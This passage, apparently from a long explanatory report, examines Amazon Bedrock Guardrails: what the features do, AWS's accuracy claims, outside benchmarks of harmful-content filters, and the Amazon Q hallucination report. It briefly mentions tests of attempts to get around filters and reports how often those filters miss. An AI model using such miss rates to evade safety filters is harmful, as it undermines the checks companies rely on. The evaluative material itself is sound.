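AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* uses the example of a rule that full-time employees with more than 12 months' service qualify for parental leave. If a full-time employee with 18 months' service asks about leave and the model says yes, the result is "valid". If the employee has only six months' service, the same answer would be "satisfiable" under this rule alone, meaning that it could be true or false, because the rule grants leave to one group without denying it to everyone else. For the result to be "invalid", the company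 needs another rule that excludes employees with shorter service.

AWS's phrase "mathematically sound" is accurate for the solver but not for the whole process, since AWS acknowledges that the translation can contain errors. The company sets how many of the translating models must agree before the solver's result counts. A "valid" result covers only what the variables capture. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student's claim to an extension, based on a fake doctor's note, that might pass if no variable records whether the note is genuine. The checks work only in US English. They never block anything themselves, so the application has to decide whether to send the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for more information.

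AWS made the checks generally available in August 2025, with PwC, Wood's employer at the time, as launch collaborator. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) describes a system the two companies built that uses the checks to test electricity companies' plans for power cuts. In June 2026 AWS added a tool, announced in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), that revises a company's rules until they pass the company's own tests, so the tests themselves need to be right.

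Image filtering also began as a preview in December 2024. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enhances generative AI application safety with new capabilities* announced the feature's general release in April 2025. The content filters can now check images in the same categories as text. In AWS's demonstration, a diagram of ways around a company's network security triggered the misconduct filter, as a written request did.

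The same release changed how the older safeguards work. Companies could now mask personal information in prompts; before, they could only block it. In Wood's time, the bank would have had to either make its second customer retype the question without the account number or let the number through to the model. Companies also gained a detect mode, which reports what a guardrail would have blocked without blocking it, so they can test settings on real traffic.

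The Standard tier followed in June 2025 for content filters and denied topics. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025), it handles typing errors better than the Classic tier and supports up to 60 languages, while Classic supports English, French and Spanish. Standard also allows 1,000 characters for a topic's definition, compared with 200 in Classic, according to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*. To use Standard, a company must let AWS route its checks to other regions, which some regulated companies will want to examine first.

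Since April 2026, a large organisation has been able to enforce one guardrail across all its AWS accounts. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026), departments and individual applications can add their own guardrails, and Bedrock applies them all together. A team can therefore make the rules stricter but can't loosen them.

The June changes were for agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps and use other software. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) announced an interface that lets a developer pick different checks for each step without saving a guardrail first. The interface checks for harmful content, prompt attacks and personal information, and returns scores without blocking or masking anything. A day later, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now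 supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced guardrails for the gateway between an agent and its tools. These guardrails can check what the agent sends to a tool, which probably closes part of the gap that let the email address through unmasked, at least for tools behind the gateway. The gateway is outside the agent's code, so the agent can't skip the check.

### What the customer decides and what AWS decides

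| Safeguard | The customer decides | AWS decides |
|---|---|---|
| Content filters | Strength for each category, in prompts and in answers | The categories, their definitions and the classifier |
| Denied topics | The topics and their wording | How to judge whether text matches |
| Word filters | Its own list, and whether to use the profanity list | The contents of the profanity list |
| PII redaction | Which types to block or mask, and any custom patterns | The built-in types and the model that detects them |
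| Grounding check | The source text and both thresholds | How to calculate the scores |
| Automated Reasoning checks | The rules, and how far the translations must agree | The translating models and the solver |

The customer also writes the refusal messages and chooses whether each safeguard applies to prompts, answers or both, where the safeguard allows it. AWS automatically updates the models behind the safeguards, which can change the results even if the customer's settings stay the same, so it advises customers to keep testing. Saving a version of a guardrail preserves the bank's threshold of 0.80, but an answer that scores 0.82 this month might score 0.78 after an update.

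Neither the customer's settings nor AWS's updates to the filters change the foundation model or its training. After the guardrail blocks the answer with the wrong credit card charge, the model is just as likely to give the same answer to the next bank customer who asks. An application that uses the model without a guardrail would pass that answer on. To make the error less likely, the bank would have to add the missing charge to its documents, improve its instructions or use a different model.

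## How well the guardrails work, by Amazon's figures and by outside evidence

In July 2024 Wood told reporters that Bedrock's guardrails would stop many false answers before users saw them. In support, Amazon said that guardrails block up to 85% more harmful content and that the grounding check filters out more than 75% of hallucinated answers. AWS's announcement doesn't describe the tests behind either figure, and there is little outside evidence. In the most detailed outside test, Bedrock's filters missed more than half of the harmful examples in ten of the twelve areas covered.

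### Wood on hallucinations

"Now we can protect against erroneous, confidently wrong answers," Wood said in Tech Brew's *Amazon’s new safeguards aim to cut down on AI fictions*. He said customers in regulated industries and many others wouldn't put a system into production without guardrails, which he compared to the Monopoly instruction "do not pass go, do not collect $200".

Wood was more careful with VentureBeat. He accepted that models sometimes hallucinate and said the check "materially reduces the chance" that a user sees the result. He said this would let customers use generative AI in areas where hallucinations "really have a big impact". This claim is easier to defend than his earlier one, because by Amazon's figure the check may still miss up to a quarter of hallucinated answers.

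His point about regulated customers has some support. In AWS's announcement, the Spanish insurer MAPFRE said it used guardrails on a chatbot called Mark.IA to filter harmful content, refuse certain topics and anonymise personal data. AWS chose the testimonial, which shows that one insurer wanted the filters but contains no measurements of how often they worked.

Wood explained on stage why models fail on specialist material. He said that models trained on the public internet have a little information about many subjects, but a company's own information goes much deeper. Digiday quoted him as saying that at that depth the models "can turn a little bit into Swiss cheese", with dense information in some areas and sparse information in others. He said they do well where they have both dense information and context.

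This is a good argument for giving a model the company's documents, but it explains only some hallucinations. Mishra, the product manager for Guardrails, told SiliconANGLE that even with the right documents a model can add something from its training. Filling gaps in the model's knowledge wouldn't have helped in AWS's bank demonstration either.

### The 85% figure

AWS wrote that guardrails block "as much as 85% more harmful content" on top of the models' own protections. The Stack, a technology news site, understood the figure the same way. SiliconANGLE reported that guardrails block up to 85% of harmful content "compared to" what the models' own protections do, which could mean 85% of all harmful content. *AWS Summit New York 2024* (Crouse, 2024) reported Diya Wynn of AWS as saying that custom guardrails can reduce harmful content by up to 85%, which could mean 85% of whatever the model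 lets through.

The differences matter. Suppose a model stops 40 of 100 harmful items without any help:

| Reading of the figure | Calculation | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% more than the model alone | 40 × 1.85 | 74 | 26 |
| 85% of all harmful items | 100 × 0.85 | 85 | 15 |
| 85% of what the model lets through | 40 + (60 × 0.85) | 91 | 9 |

A customer who relied on the third reading when the first was correct would see nearly three times as much harmful content as expected.

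The first reading, which is AWS's own wording, also has an upper limit. If a model already stops more than 54 of 100 harmful items, the filters can't stop 85% more, because the total would exceed 100. The figure must therefore come from a model that let many harmful items through, or from an unusually hard set of examples. "As much as" suggests that it was the best of several results, but AWS doesn't name the models, describe the examples or say how many harmless items the filters blocked. The last omission is the most serious, because a filter that blocked everything would also stop all the harmful content.

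AWS later changed the figure and, apparently, what it measured. In April 2025 AWS said that guardrails detect harmful text and images "with up to 88% accuracy". In a post republished by HKU SPACE AI Hub as *Build responsible AI applications with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, AWS says instead that they block up to 88% more harmful content. Accuracy normally means the share of all decisions that are right, including decisions to let harmless material through. If 5 of every 100 messages are harmful, a filter that never blocks anything is 95% accurate. So 88% might be good or poor, depending on the mix of harmful and harmless messages, which AWS doesn't give.

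### The 75% figure

The figure for hallucinations is clearer, though reporters differed on whether 75% was a minimum or a maximum. AWS said "over 75%" for retrieval-augmented generation and summaries, and VentureBeat said "more than 75 percent". Tech Brew wrote "as much as 75%", and Digiday, which attributed the result to Amazon's own tests, wrote "up to 75%".

Suppose a company's assistant gives 1,000 answers and 100 of them are hallucinated. At a 75% detection rate, the check blocks 75 of those and lets 25 through. AWS gives no rate for good answers blocked, so assume 5%, or 45 of the 900 good answers. Users then receive 880 answers, of which just under 3% are hallucinated, compared with 10% before. That is a material reduction, as Wood said, but users also see 120 refusals, and more than a third of those replace a good answer.

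The balance is worse for a model that hallucinates less. If only 20 of the 1,000 answers are hallucinated, the check catches 15 and misses 5, but at the same 5% rate it also blocks 49 good answers, so about three-quarters of its blocks are mistakes. A company whose model rarely hallucinates therefore needs to know the false-block rate more than the 75% detection rate.

It's also unclear what AWS counted as a hallucination. Mishra told SiliconANGLE that an answer supported by the company's documents but irrelevant to the question was "another kind of hallucination". If the test included many such answers, the share of unsupported answers caught could be higher or lower than 75%.

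AWS still claimed "over 75%" in August 2026, although both the models and the check had changed since 2024. It also says the newer Automated Reasoning checks identify correct answers with up to 99% accuracy. That figure isn't comparable with the 75%, which is the share of bad answers caught.

### Outside tests of the harmful content filters

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested Bedrock and 18 other filters on a set of more than 100,000 examples. They extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 safety policies issued by governments, companies and professional bodies, then used language models with few safety restrictions to write examples that broke each rule. They also included harmless counterparts on the same subjects, so that a filter couldn't succeed just by spotting alarming words.

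Bedrock caught between 27% and 80% of the harmful examples, depending on the area. The table compares it with Microsoft's commercial filter and a small model from IBM, for eight of the twelve areas:

| Harmful examples caught, per 100 | Bedrock | Azure Content Safety | IBM Granite Guardian (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 80 | 2 | 90 |
| Finance | 53 | 0 | 86 |
| Online communities | 50 | 11 | 87 |
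| Education | 44 | 2 | 84 |
| Writing code | 37 | 0 | 55 |
| Law | 33 | 0 | 74 |
| Messaging and posting platforms | 28 | 13 | 82 |
| EU AI Act rules | 27 | 1 | 79 |

Bedrock did much better than Microsoft's filter and OpenAI's two, but Granite Guardian caught more harmful examples in all twelve areas. The results for finance and law matter most for Wood's argument, because he said customers in those fields insisted on guardrails. Bedrock missed nearly half of the harmful examples in finance, which covered risks such as fraud, insider trading and money laundering. It missed two-thirds of those in law, which included forged documents and fabricated evidence.

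Bedrock's scores in finance, law, education and human resources imply that it wrongly flagged about 11 to 15 of every 100 harmless examples, assuming equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. Kang and colleagues report the scores as F1, which combines the share of harmful examples caught with the share of flagged examples that were harmful. The false-alarm estimate is rough and may be too high, because averaging F1 over many categories can distort it. The harmless examples were also deliberately difficult, so a bank's ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms.

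The misses may not match Bedrock's failure rate in daily use, because models wrote the examples and real customers write differently. Many of the rules, such as those on academic dishonesty, also fall outside AWS's harm categories or fit only loosely under misconduct. A university worried about cheating would write a denied topic for it, and a general comparison doesn't measure how well that would work. The paper appeared in June 2025, the month AWS released its Standard tier, so it probably describes the older filters. Two of its authors also list an affiliation with Virtue AI, an AI security company, though none of the 19 filters is a Virtue AI product.

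A later comparison, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), shows how much the choice of examples matters. Its content moderation tests don't include Bedrock, but they include Llama Guard 4, a filter from Meta that Kang and colleagues also tested. *BELLS-O* used only clearly harmful or clearly harmless requests, and Llama Guard 4 caught 70% of the harmful ones. In Kang's test it caught 3% to 76%, depending on the area. The best filters in *BELLS-O* caught 93% to 96%, and one of them, Qwen3Guard, raised no false alarms on 300 harmless requests. Bedrock might do well on such a test too. AWS has published a percentage without its test set, and almost any filter could reach that percentage on some set of examples.

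*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) compares commercial filters, including Bedrock's, on two sets of prompts. One contains harmful requests and attempts to get around the filters. The other contains ordinary tasks and harmless questions that look dangerous, including some from medicine and law. The paper concludes that stronger security often makes a system less useful, the same trade-off a company faces when it sets a threshold. All five authors work for Enkrypt AI, whose own filter is in the comparison, so the paper's ranking of rivals is weak evidence. The general conclusion is more believable because it applies to Enkrypt's product too.

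### Personal data and grounding

There appears to be no published outside test of Bedrock's PII redaction or grounding check. The nearest evidence on personal data concerns Amazon Comprehend, a separate AWS service that analyses text. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a large document collection, compared four detectors with human annotations on 1,773 documents. Comprehend found 77% of the documents containing a US Social Security number, compared with 70% for Microsoft's detector, 93% for Google's and 97% for Presidio. The Bedrock filter may do better or worse than Comprehend, but a bank should test its own redaction before relying on it, because Comprehend missed 23% of these documents even though Social Security numbers have a fixed format.

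Research suggests that checking a text against its source is hard even for large models. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, tested whether four of them could find the exact claims that a source didn't support. The best reached an F1 of 0.67, where 1 would be perfect. The models tended to flag details the text had merely left out. They also did poorly on statements that were true but absent from the source, apparently because they had learned them in training. Bedrock's check has an easier task, since it only scores the whole answer. It caught one true but unsupported statement in Gupta's demonstration, but a single example doesn't show how often it would catch others.

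Real failures show why a source text matters. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected 68 documented conversations in which chatbots had embarrassed or harmed the organisations running them. False or invented information was the most common problem, found in more than a third of the cases reviewed. The study then ran the conversations through ten filters, not including Bedrock. Microsoft's caught 49% of them and OpenAI's 12%. The most sensitive, LLM Guard, caught 76% but also flagged 40% of the corrected, harmless versions.

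Le Jeune and colleagues attribute the misses partly to a lack of reliable information to check against. A hate or violence filter won't catch a polite, plausible but wrong answer about a discount. This supports AWS's decision to add a check against the company's own documents, though 68 public incidents are too few to predict how much it would help.

### Reviews from 2023 and 2024

Reviewers of the guardrails relied mainly on AWS's descriptions. The Stack called the grounding check "in no way a silver bullet". It said customers would have to judge the quality of their own source data and decide how much error to tolerate, and that the check can't stop employees from acting on false answers from other systems. For comparison, it cited a Stanford study of two specialised AI legal services, one of which hallucinated more than 34% of the time. If a check caught three-quarters of those errors,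 8 or 9 hallucinated answers in every 100 would still reach the lawyer, which is too many for legal work.

Zeus Kerravala, the analyst who interviewed Wynn and Mishra for SiliconANGLE, was more favourable. He found it encouraging that a company of Amazon's size was adding such protections, but said they "should be table stakes", meaning the minimum any supplier should offer. VentureBeat observed that most services offering a range of models, including Microsoft's, already had similar features. Futurum Group's earlier *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock Show AWS Gets Generative AI* praised the first version. That version had no grounding check, so the praise is for the idea of adjustable filters and does not cover hallucinations.

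### The Amazon Q report

Amazon had reason to take hallucinations seriously in its own products. On 1 December 2023, three days after Wood demonstrated the Amazon Q assistant at re:Invent, Platformer's *Amazon’s Q has ‘severe hallucinations’ and leaks confidential data in public preview* cited leaked internal documents according to which Q was revealing the locations of AWS data centres, internal discount programmes and unreleased features. An employee had rated the incident "sev 2", serious enough to call engineers in at night and keep them working through the weekend. According to another document, Q might give out-of-date security information that could put customers' accounts at risk.

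Amazon told Platformer that employees were giving feedback through the usual channels and that it had identified no security issue from that feedback. After publication, it added, "Amazon Q has not leaked confidential information." It gave GeekWire the same denial. Amazon didn't specifically deny the hallucinations, and Platformer noted that the risks in the internal document were typical of large language models.

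The case can't show whether Bedrock's guardrails work, because Q is a different product, the guardrails had entered preview only that week, and neither report says that Q used them. It does show that employees can report false answers from a model even when their company has the model's documents, engineers and filters in-house.

It also shows which failures the guardrails would probably have missed. A grounding check wouldn't catch outdated security advice if the source document was outdated too. PII redaction might mask a data centre's street address, but it has no built-in type for an unreleased feature or an internal discount. A company would do better to keep documents containing those details away from the assistant.
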